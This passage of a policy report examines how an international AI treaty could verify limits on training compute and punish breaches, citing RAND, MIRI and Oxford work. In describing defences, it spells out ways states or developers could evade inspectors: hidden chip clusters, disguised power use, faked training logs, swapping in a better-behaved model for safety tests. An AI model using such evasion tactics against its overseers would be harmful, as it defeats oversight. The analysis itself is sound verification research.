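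In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio recommends combining this flexibility with the stricter checks of nuclear agreements. Countries would agree on a definition of frontier models and on thresholds for closer scrutiny. They would require developers to report incidents, protect model weights and submit dangerous systems to independent tests. Technical experts would revise the rules regularly, and political bodies would impose consequences on those that ignored them. Palacio wants developing countries to have a voice alongside the leading AI powers.

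An agreement that required AI models to pass safety tests would mostly regulate how developers behave, leaving them free to build more powerful models that passed. It would give up fewer of AI's benefits than a halt, but it would depend heavily on the quality of the tests. A country could keep every promise and still allow a dangerous model because the evaluators had missed something. Brundage (2026) also finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' claims about safety and security.

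Palacio answers the complaint that regulation would hold back innovation by arguing that nobody would board an aircraft whose safety depended on the manufacturer's goodwill. A more serious problem is that broad frameworks tend to bind nobody. The United States, for example, has left the Paris Agreement twice. Palacio proposes tests and consequences to make an AI framework stricter, but the article does not say what the consequences would be. Stricter terms might also deter countries that would sign a looser agreement.

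Supporters of the framework approach can point to the ozone layer, where a convention that set no limits led to binding limits within two years. Conditions there were unusually favourable because a few companies made most of the harmful gases and could develop substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no substitute for training better models.

### Few members or many?

A group of countries could also start without China. "Chips for Peace," a proposal published in Lawfare, calls for the United States and its democratic allies to regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and work together to stop other countries from undermining these efforts. Allies already trust one another more than rivals do, and they control much of the chip supply chain. But such a group would not promise China any American restraint, and fear of a Chinese lead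 would still drive American developers.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who joins first | How the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Computation, chips and research | United States and China | Both must agree |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Computation, chips and research | As many countries as possible, including the major powers | Majority of a 15-member council |
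| Miotti | Superintelligence itself | United States, then others | No procedure given |
| Palacio | Mainly developers' conduct | A broad range of countries | Regular reviews |
| Lawfare | Development and use of frontier AI | United States and allies | Mainly through members' own laws |

Two countries can change a treaty between them quickly if both want to, but either can block a change. Having more members reduces each country's power to obstruct but usually makes negotiations longer. The Montreal Protocol eases this problem by separating two kinds of change. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members try to reach consensus on tightening the limits for a chemical already covered, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can bind everyone.

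An AI treaty could use the same approach. Countries might agree in advance to let a large majority lower the training ceiling by up to a factor of three each year, roughly the rate at which better methods have weakened such limits. Any new kind of restriction, such as controls on how people use existing models, would still need each country's consent.

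## How could compliance with limits on AI be checked?

A limit on training reassures a rival only if someone can check whether developers stay within it. Satellites can't observe computation, but large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and inspectors can count chips. Under most plans for checking an AI agreement, inspectors would therefore first find out how many chips exist and where they are, then require the owners to account for what the chips computed.

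### Following chips from the factory

Very few companies can make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that fewer than 20 factories make leading AI chips. Inspectors at those factories could record every new chip and track it to the data centre that bought it.

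Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had identified the buildings that house far fewer of the chips, about 15%, although it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources.

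A government can do better than Epoch because it can order owners to declare their chips. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, check the identity numbers on a random sample of chips against the register, and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think a register and physical counts could be in place within a year, since neither needs new technology. They would track chips rather than search for data centres, because few of the world's tens of thousands of data centres house AI chips, and because a developer can divide a training run among several sites.

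A chip could also report its own position. It would sign messages to several servers with a secret key stored inside it, and the servers would time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to four years to set up. The main obstacle is security, because anyone who extracted the key could send the replies from somewhere else.

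### How much could a declared site hide?

Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in ordinary training, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100. It performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would take about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips running for 29 days. At the faster speed the draft assumes for favourable conditions, the same run would take about 11,600 chip-days.

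Suppose a company declares a site with 10,000 of the slower chips, which together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If the company can explain 90% of this activity, the other 10% could hide one full run at the ceiling. At a site with 100,000 chips, an unexplained 1% would be enough to hide such a run. The accounting therefore has to become more precise as sites grow, unless the ceiling rises with them.

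This is a problem for a ceiling as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of how to check AI work, covers only activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand of the chips above would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, sixteen times the draft treaty's ceiling. A run at the ceiling could fall within the margin of error of some of the study's methods. The study is a RAND working paper and has not had formal peer review.

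Baker and colleagues break the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- The declared work really happened as the owner described it.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- The country has no large undeclared groups of chips.

A cheat will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake. If inspectors had an 80% chance of noticing a secret run at a declared site but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden site, a careful cheat would build the hidden site, and the chance of detection would be about 10%. Better monitoring of declared data centres would not raise that chance unless inspectors also got better at finding hidden ones.

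### Accounting for chip time

In compute accounting, the owner of a data centre lists everything its chips did and shows that this work took nearly all their running time. The log of a training run would include the code, the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model weights saved during the run. Inspectors would measure the running time independently, for example with electricity meters on the servers.

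This check is difficult because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Baker and colleagues report that a chip may work at under 1% to about 90% of its top speed, depending on the task and the skill of the engineers. Suppose the 10,000-chip site, whose chips each have a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, declares 10²⁵ FLOP of work for the month. At 40% of top speed, that work would take about 289,000 of the site's 300,000 chip-days, and the remaining 11,000 would be too few for a run at the ceiling.

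But if the engineers had secretly reached 50%, the same work would have taken only 231,000 chip-days, leaving 69,000 to spare, enough for almost three such runs at the higher speed. If inspectors assumed 50% everywhere to guard against this, an honest company working at 40% would seem unable to explain nearly a quarter of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors calculate the best speed each kind of work could realistically reach and help honest owners reach it.

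Chips also repeat some calculations during training, because redoing one can be quicker than fetching the answer from memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Repetition could innocently explain the difference, but a cheating company could give the same explanation while avoiding most of the repetition and using the spare computation for something else.

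If the accounts don't balance and nobody can resolve the discrepancy, inspectors can ask the owner to turn the chips off and use a meter to confirm that they have no power. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this last resort when they conclude that governments could already control the chips at declared sites. But shutting down a large data centre over a disputed estimate would be very expensive for its owner and customers.

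### Repeating samples of the work

A company could account for all its computing time by logging invented work, so inspectors also have to test whether the log is true. They can take two consecutive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), repeat the training between them on computers they trust, and check whether the result matches the second. For a model that serves customers, they can rerun a random sample of the logged questions and compare the answers.

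Suppose a log divides a training run into 1,000 segments and the company invented 50 of them. Inspectors who reran 50 randomly chosen segments would have about a 93% chance of picking at least one fake, and the check would take only a twentieth of the original computation. But if the company instead joined two genuine runs and presented them as one, only the segment at the join would be false, and the same check would have a 5% chance of finding it.

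Inspectors therefore also need tests that take little computation, so that they can apply them to every segment. They could look for sudden jumps in the model weights, or check that each checkpoint performs especially well on the data it was just trained on. They could also require the company to start from random weights and process its data in a random order it can't choose, which would prevent it from designing a convincing fake in advance.

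That last rule doesn't suit some reinforcement learning, because the model produces part of its training data during training, and developers can't shuffle data before it exists. This is a serious gap now that so much of developers' progress comes from reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generates the data instead.

Researchers have also described subtler tricks. The company's "training" program might copy out a finished model hidden in the data. Inspectors could search the code for such tricks, but the defences target those researchers have thought of so far, and nobody has shown that the list is complete. Even if the company is honest, repeating the training may not give exactly the same numbers, because chips working in parallel can add them up in a different order. Inspectors have to allow for small differences without letting a cheat hide large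 ones.

### Watching the cables and the power supply

When thousands of chips train one model, they must constantly exchange updates to its weights. Inspectors could attach network taps, devices that copy some of this traffic, and compare the copies with the declared work. A tap between individual chips would give the most detail, but it could fill a one-terabyte drive in as little as a tenth of a second, so it would have to keep only a random sample. Installing it would also require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Tapping the slower connections between servers would be easier but would miss much of what happens inside each server.

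*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a group of chips. The two sides would not need to agree on a processor they both trust. The method could provide evidence about what the chips did, but it would not establish whether the work was legal or whether other chips were hidden elsewhere.

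Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips instead of reading the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. If a model has 100 billion weights and the update to each weight takes two bytes, one full exchange of updates would be 200 gigabytes, which would take more than five hours over a link that carried 10 megabytes per second. The same link could carry over a thousand pages of text every second, so the chips could still answer customers' questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

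Inspectors could check such limits by inspecting the cables and monitoring them with cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would be possible within a year and call it one of the most effective options if governments needed an agreement soon. The limits would interfere with services that send images or video, and they might fail if developers learned to train with less communication. They are also poorly suited to enforcing a very low ceiling on training compute, because a single group of 128 chips, running at the speed in the earlier example, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months.

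Power use is another clue to whether chips are training a model or answering questions, since the two tend to draw electricity in different patterns. A state could disguise the pattern by training a little less efficiently. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would add perhaps 20% to the cost, which a government could easily afford. To make the disguise harder, an inspector could first watch the code while the chips did approved work and record the power pattern. After that, the inspector would need only the electrical measurements until the pattern changed.

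Researchers have begun to test such sensors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip. The recordings cover training, customer service and work unrelated to AI, and in some the researchers hid periods of training inside declared customer service.

### Records from inside the chip

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Many already have secure boot, which is meant to let them start only with approved basic software. That software could make a chip sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. Inspectors would then need to infer much less from electricity use or cabling.

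But a certificate is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. Baker and colleagues note that researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions of these security features in 2024 alone. The governments their study considers would have far more money and time than those researchers, and would physically possess the chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling a chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

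One alternative is to enclose the AI chip in a sealed box with a second, simpler processor that monitors it and disables the chip if anyone opens the box. The second processor would be easier to secure because it wouldn't have to be fast. Scher and Thiergart estimate that these boxes would take two to five years to develop. If the boxes worked well, inspectors might not need to know where each chip was, because the boxes would enforce the rules anywhere.

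### How can a developer prove compliance without revealing its secrets?

Many of these checks require the model weights, the code or the data, which are exactly what a developer least wants a rival to see. New START's inspectors faced the same trade-off when they counted warheads under covers. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the University of Oxford, describe a digital equivalent. It would work in five steps:

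1. As the developer's chips work, software turns each important file into a short string of characters, known as a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, and the developer can't find a different file that gives the same string.
2. The inspectors receive the strings but not the files.
3. When they want to check something, the developer sends the encrypted file to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
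4. A computer there recalculates the string. If it matches, the developer has supplied the original file, and the computer runs the inspectors' test on it.
5. Only the result leaves the building, for example "pass" or "fail".

The strings prove that the developer hasn't swapped the files since, but not that the chips used those files. A dishonest developer could make valid strings from an invented training run. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that equipment outside the developer's control produce the strings automatically, using either security features in the chips or sealed devices on the network cables.

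Very little information has to leave the neutral data centre. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 trillion bits, while a thousand pass-or-fail results would reveal at most a thousand bits. A "pass" on a compute limit would also show that the developer had stayed below the limit without showing how far below, so rivals would be less likely to learn from inspections exactly how close the race is.

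The same arrangement could make tests of finished models more credible. A developer could cheat on a safety test by submitting a weaker or better-behaved model than the one customers use. Matching strings would show that the tested model was the one in use. If developers ever agreed on a limit based on perplexity, the neutral data centre could make scores comparable by running the same secret test material on every company's models.

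According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has already used such technology on a small scale, in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. The trial ran on existing security features, though, which might not withstand an attack by a government. Even a secure test can assess an AI system poorly. MIRI's *Summary* of its survey, from March 2026, warns that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

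### Why must both sides trust the device?

A data centre's owner has good reason to fear monitoring equipment from a rival country. A power meter might contain a hidden radio, and a network tap might contain a switch that could disable the servers during a war. The inspectors fear that the owner has altered the equipment so that it always shows compliance. Both sides need to trust the equipment, because otherwise the owner won't install it or the inspectors won't believe its readings.

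Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides use the same simple, published design and watch each other make the devices. Each side could then take apart a random sample. If someone had tampered with 1% of a large batch, opening 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad device. Once the devices were in place, seals would show whether anyone had opened them. The owner would keep them disconnected from the internet, and inspectors would read the results on site while the owner's staff watched.

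Checking an advanced AI chip in this way would be much harder. It can have up to 100 layers, and engineers have to strip them away one at a time to see the whole structure, which destroys the chip. American inspectors would have to worry about secret features in Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors about those in Nvidia's. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in new devices outside the chip, which older and less secretive factories could make. Precise measurements might require millions of devices, one for every chip. Using one per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

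The neutral data centre needs similar safeguards. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply and operate the computers, so they know that nobody has interfered with the test. The developer controls the building and can search people as they leave, block radio signals and limit how much data goes out, to make sure that nobody carries away the model.

### Asking the people who do the work

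Staff can reveal things that no sensor would record, including their employer's plans to fool the sensors. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose each person who knew of a violation had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year would be about 87% if 100 people knew and 18% if ten did.

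A treaty could require each developer to send its relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control. If all visits lasted equally long, the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Inspectors could show employees the parts of the company's declaration that their work should have taught them about and ask whether those parts were accurate. They could also interview employees separately and look for contradictions, keeping to an agreed list of topics to protect trade secrets.

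These programmes would be quick to set up, but a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people and keep them under surveillance. AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs, though Baker and colleagues expect projects would still need some, such as managers and data-centre technicians.

Governments would also keep using spies and national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, which don't depend on the other side's cooperation. Intercepted messages or human sources might reveal what happens inside the data centres that satellites find. Smaller countries without such services could rely partly on the United States and China, since each would be eager to expose the other's violations. But a government may be unable to publish its best evidence without revealing how it got it.

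### Six overlapping layers

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle confirm all four claims on its own.

| Layer | Evidence it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip did | A government might hack them |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips, for comparison with declared work | The best versions need new hardware |
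| Electrical and other sensors, with repeated samples | Running time, power use and proof that declared work happened | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A secret project might involve few people |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Secret communications and human sources | Other countries can't easily check it |

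The overlap is deliberate. If each layer had only a 10% chance of exposing a violation in a given year, and the layers were independent, all six together would have a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶). That is about twice the chance needed in the earlier example to deter a party with a 5% yearly chance of a decisive win. Trying to evade one layer can also make detection by another more likely. To defeat the security features in its chips, a government would need engineers to find a flaw and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might talk.

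The combined chance of detection would probably be lower than 47%, because one precaution can weaken several layers at once. A government that kept its secret project to a few trusted people would make whistleblowers, interviews and foreign spies less useful. Baker and colleagues call the layers only "largely independent".

### What could work now?

| Method | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
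|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Some assurance with little preparation | Quick to set up, but not reliable enough alone | Likely to be effective |
| Existing security features in chips | Probably open to hacking | Could soon cover an important share of chips | Probably not secure against leading governments |
| New devices outside the chips | Cheats could get round them until researchers solve several problems | Perhaps several months of focused work | Two to five years for sealed boxes; under a year for limits on connections |
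| Private checks on trusted computers | Still to be built and tested | Possible within a few years | One to five years to repeat samples of work |

All three reports conclude that governments could eventually check limits on large-scale AI, but none finds that the full set of tools is ready. Harack and colleagues judge that rules for computation in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about checking AI in weapons, because armies would have to let rivals examine mobile and highly secret equipment.

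The reports disagree most about security features in existing chips. Harack and colleagues hope these could allow checks to start quickly. Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, doubt that the features would withstand a determined government. Past flaws in such features support this doubt, though existing chips could still be useful if inspectors also watched them with cameras.

Scher and Thiergart agree with Harack and colleagues that most of the methods need years of research, but they are more optimistic about checking an agreement that governments needed very soon. This is mainly because they expect that inspectors who could enter every data centre and read the code would need little of the missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that states will want to keep even military uses of AI hidden, which rules out such access. How soon governments could check a treaty therefore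 depends a good deal on whether they fear the alternative enough to let inspectors in.

The three reports share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Scher also helped write the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford report and the RAND paper. Much of what they recommend has never been tested against a capable opponent. Baker and colleagues want security experts and intelligence agencies to try to break the verification systems before they are mass-produced.

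This work has received little funding. Baker and colleagues cited $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on the sealed-box approach, about the price of 137 H100 chips, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. Scher and Thiergart think one simple use of the boxes, reporting a chip's location, would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. If governments started only after signing a treaty, they would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, interviews and restricted cables for at least the first two or three years.

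## What could a party do without being noticed?

A government could hide some violations of a treaty on advanced AI much more easily than others. The table ranks seven activities from most to least visible, assuming that inspectors can visit declared data centres and that states keep spying on one another. The order is a rough judgement that nobody has tested.

| Activity | What others might notice | What makes it hard to see |
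|---|---|---|
| Building a large data centre | Construction, power lines and chip orders | Very little, though its purpose may be unclear |
| Training a large model | Thousands of chips working together for weeks | Several smaller sites can share the work |
| Running many copies of a model | Heavy chip use | It resembles ordinary customer service |
| Improving a model after training | Some chip use, reports from staff | It can take far less computation |
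| Research by a small team | Experts who change jobs or stop publishing | It needs few people and few chips |
| Copying stolen weights | Perhaps traces on the victim's network | The victim still has the original |
| Military use on small devices | The device itself | The software is secret and invisible from outside |

A training run is easiest to detect when it all happens at one large site. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. At the time, most of the industry's electricity went to work unrelated to AI, so power use alone would not expose such a cluster.

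Monitoring the use of a finished model is even harder, because inspectors would have to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a few closely guarded data centres, but a large model's weights can fit on a portable drive. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that protecting weights from foreign governments would require unprecedented security. A thief would also avoid the training run that inspectors watch for, but would still need a lot of chips to run many copies of the stolen model.

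Small devices are the hardest to verify because two drones can look identical even when only one of them chooses its own targets. Harack and colleagues judge that rules for AI-enabled weapons can be verified to a "very limited" extent today, and only to a limited extent after five years of serious work. The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen concerns this kind of AI.

### Research that needs few chips

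Limits on chips alone would not stop much AI research. According to early work cited by MIRI, researchers developed about two-thirds of recent AI innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds also took less than 10²² FLOP of experiments, an amount that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

MIRI also proposes monitoring researchers. Leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. One MIRI researcher guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current pace if the top 500 people stopped. Auditors inside the companies could check what those people were working on. Such checks would become less useful as models do more of the research, which MIRI gives as a main reason for reaching an agreement soon.

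Inspectors could also allow only approved training methods in runs above 10²² FLOP. A secret team might still discover a better method, but the team couldn't test it at scale on declared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with research limits, some aimed at covert projects. It ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits, which can help in choosing what to try first but isn't evidence that any of them works.

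### Why a compute threshold decays

The draft treaty would restrict research because better training methods gradually weaken a limit on computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, matching a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train will take 10²⁴ ÷ rᵗ FLOP after t years. The last column shows how long it would be before this took only 10²² FLOP and so escaped monitoring under the draft treaty.

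| Yearly fall in computation needed | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10²³ | Almost 8 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ | A little over 4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | About 2.5 years |

Scher and Thiergart use a rate of about threefold a year, from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. That study's 95% range was equivalent to between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold. Sixfold is faster than any of these, but Scher and Thiergart warn that AI could speed up the research, and METR's November report on Anthropic suggests that this may have begun.

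The average rate may also exaggerate what a small secret project would gain. In an online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together, one participant claimed that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large scale. Another thought researchers would probably find a method efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. A treaty's limits on chips could last for decades if the first participant is right, but could fail suddenly if the second is.

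Hardware improves too. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year as they did the year before. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in methods, this would cut the electricity needed for the same training result to about a twenty-third after two years.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but would then have to monitor more universities and small companies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blogger who helped write the scenario expects deals between distrustful states to become impossible once academic hardware can train a dangerous model. The threshold's declining usefulness is less of a problem for a government that mainly fears being overtaken. Better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so the largest projects may stay ahead, and inspectors could concentrate on those.

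### How large could a secret project be?

The modelling behind Plan A, the deal in AI Futures Project's scenario, assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before signing. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar figure of 1.5%, with inspectors locating the other 98.5% of existing chips mostly from the size of data centres and suppliers' sales records. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that owners could declare.

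These figures are more optimistic than outsiders can currently confirm. In the Epoch AI count described earlier, about 17% of advanced chips had small or unknown owners. Governments would have much better access than Epoch, but they would still have to account for most of those chips.

Smuggling makes it harder to count a country's chips, because smuggled chips are missing from sales records or listed under a false destination. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. China might declare these chips under a treaty, especially if doing so carried no penalty. If it left them out, American inspectors would have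 no reliable total to check its declaration against.

MIRI's researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring worldwide, but stresses that nobody knows the real number. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 10,000 of these chips would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and 500,000 would reach it in under an hour and a half. Secret violations of that ceiling would therefore be quite feasible. A run a thousand times larger would take about two months on 500,000 chips and eight years on 10,000. How dangerous the hidden chips are depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs, which is also unknown.

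MIRI expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out. But if a tenth of the chips failed each year while training methods improved threefold, the stock's effective computing power would still grow 2.7-fold a year. Wear would help only if the treaty also slowed research, or at least kept new methods from the secret project.

### How soon would anyone find it?

According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because computation drives most progress. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. If computation were all that mattered, the open projects could do in a month what would take the secret one almost 17 years.

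The scenario requires companies to publish their algorithms, which makes the problem of secret projects worse in one respect. Publication lets everyone check for dangerous research, but it also lets a secret project use the results without doing the research itself. If the United States and China shared the results only with each other, as one reader proposed, each government could still use them in secret.

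A slow project gives investigators more time. If they had a 10% chance of finding it each year, they would have a 65% chance of finding it within ten years. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that even a huge project can stay hidden for longer than that, although no inspectors were looking for it. AI Futures Project's estimate of a decade assumes that the secret project never gets much more efficient than the open ones. A single breakthrough could let it finish sooner.

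### When an alarm is false

Honest developers will sometimes look guilty. Suppose inspectors test 500 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules. The test flags a violator 95% of the time, but it also flags 2% of honest sites. It will flag about ten honest sites and probably the guilty one, so the chance that a flagged site is cheating is only about 9%. If a second test with the same accuracy also flags the site, and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, the chance rises to about 82%.

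An ambiguous finding can also divide the people who receive it. If a suspicious power reading is five times as likely at a cheating site as at an honest one, an official who thought the chance of cheating was 1% should raise it to about 5%. A colleague who thought it was 30% should raise it to about 68%, and may want to retaliate at once. In the earlier example of repeated play, even a small risk of wrongful retaliation made an agreement noticeably less valuable.

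Arms control treaties deal with this through private consultation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a commission for questions about their first agreements to limit nuclear arms. The following year American officials asked about new silos at Soviet missile bases. Silos for missiles would have been a violation, but the Soviet side replied that these were launch-control posts. American intelligence eventually agreed, and Washington closed the matter in 1977. Neither government had to accuse the other publicly or back down.

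Four years would be far too long for a suspected AI breakout, in which a party rushes to gain a decisive capability before others can respond. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification, but in that time a data centre with 100,000 chips could complete about 35 training runs, each as large as the draft treaty allows. An AI treaty could require the owner to suspend the disputed work during the consultation, while inspectors repeated part of it or questioned staff. Honest owners would be less likely to resist if they were compensated.

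Clear records also make disputes easier to settle. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), nuclear inspectors check the layout of a state's plants as well as its material. An odd reading is less alarming when the other evidence agrees with the state's declaration. Inspectors of AI data centres would need similar records made before a dispute, because they can't easily reconstruct what a chip was doing last month.

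### Does every violation have to be caught?

Supporters of a treaty reply that inspectors don't need to find every hidden chip. During the US Senate's debate on the INF Treaty in 1988, the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which takes much longer to turn into a weapon.

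To use this standard for AI, governments would have to agree on how much secret computation matters and how quickly it could become dangerous. MIRI discusses having international authorities run a supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a secret project might have. This could show how far a cheating party might have got, but it could also create the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. MIRI's researcher takes no firm position on the idea.

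Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that there could be very little time to detect a party that broke away. As Plan A's declared data centres grew and its list of banned techniques lengthened, that party could use the banned techniques in the larger data centres. AI systems might then improve one another so fast that a secret project had superintelligence within a week. With the six overlapping layers described earlier, the chance of detection would be 47% over a year but only about 1.2% in any one week. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion would restrict the number of chips instead, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. A party that broke away would then have less hardware to redirect.

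War on the Rocks also questions the comparison with nuclear weapons. Some nuclear agreements could work despite uncertainty because a few hidden warheads would still leave both sides vulnerable to each other's missiles. An AI race might end in a lasting monopoly, so the parties may not have that reassurance.

Whether governments could meet Nitze's standard therefore depends on the activity. They could probably meet it for building large data centres, and for very large training runs once inspectors had full access, because both take months and many chips. They might meet it for running millions of copies of a model, if they controlled most of the chips. For improvements after training and research by small teams, they could meet it only while the results still needed large-scale computation to become dangerous. They could not count on noticing the theft of weights in time, so they would have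 to prevent it with better security. Limits on AI in small weapons fail the standard, and armies would obey those limits mainly if they had their own reasons to want humans in control.

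## What would happen to a party that broke the agreement?

Suppose American officials notice a suspicious power reading at a Chinese data centre declared as handling only customer service. They have to judge whether the evidence is good enough, persuade whoever has authority to act, choose a response, and carry it out before the data centre finishes its work.

In their draft for MIRI, Scher and colleagues set deadlines for much of this process. After an American complaint, China would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the United States wasn't satisfied with the explanation, it could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. China would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval, and in the meantime foreign officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year and could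 reject individual inspectors.

Even if the council agreed at once, inspectors might arrive six days after the complaint, by which time a large data centre could already have finished the banned training. The council might never agree, since China could block the inspection. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. China or the United States could block any of these measures against itself.

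### The veto in the Security Council

Several arms control treaties refer serious breaches to the UN Security Council, which can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every UN member. A decision needs nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

The council can therefore punish a state only while no permanent member protects it. The council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. In May 2022, China and Russia vetoed further sanctions over its missile tests. In March 2024, Russia also vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions.

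Scher and colleagues list an appeal to the UN Security Council among the steps a country should normally try before using force. An appeal against the United States or China, the two countries most capable of a serious breach of an AI treaty, would fail because each could veto the resolution.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

The ozone treaty relied on trade restrictions instead of the Security Council. In 1990 its members stopped buying the main ozone-destroying gases from countries that had not joined, and in 1993 they stopped selling to them. They also restricted imports of goods containing the gases, such as refrigerators. An outsider could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same standards as members. The restrictions applied automatically, so members did not have to vote to punish each outsider.

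Every UN member state eventually joined, and the treaty has ended almost all production of the gases it originally covered. The economist Scott Barrett credits the trade limits for much of the high membership. Cheap substitutes also helped, as did a fund that paid developing countries to switch, so it is hard to say how much the trade limits achieved alone.

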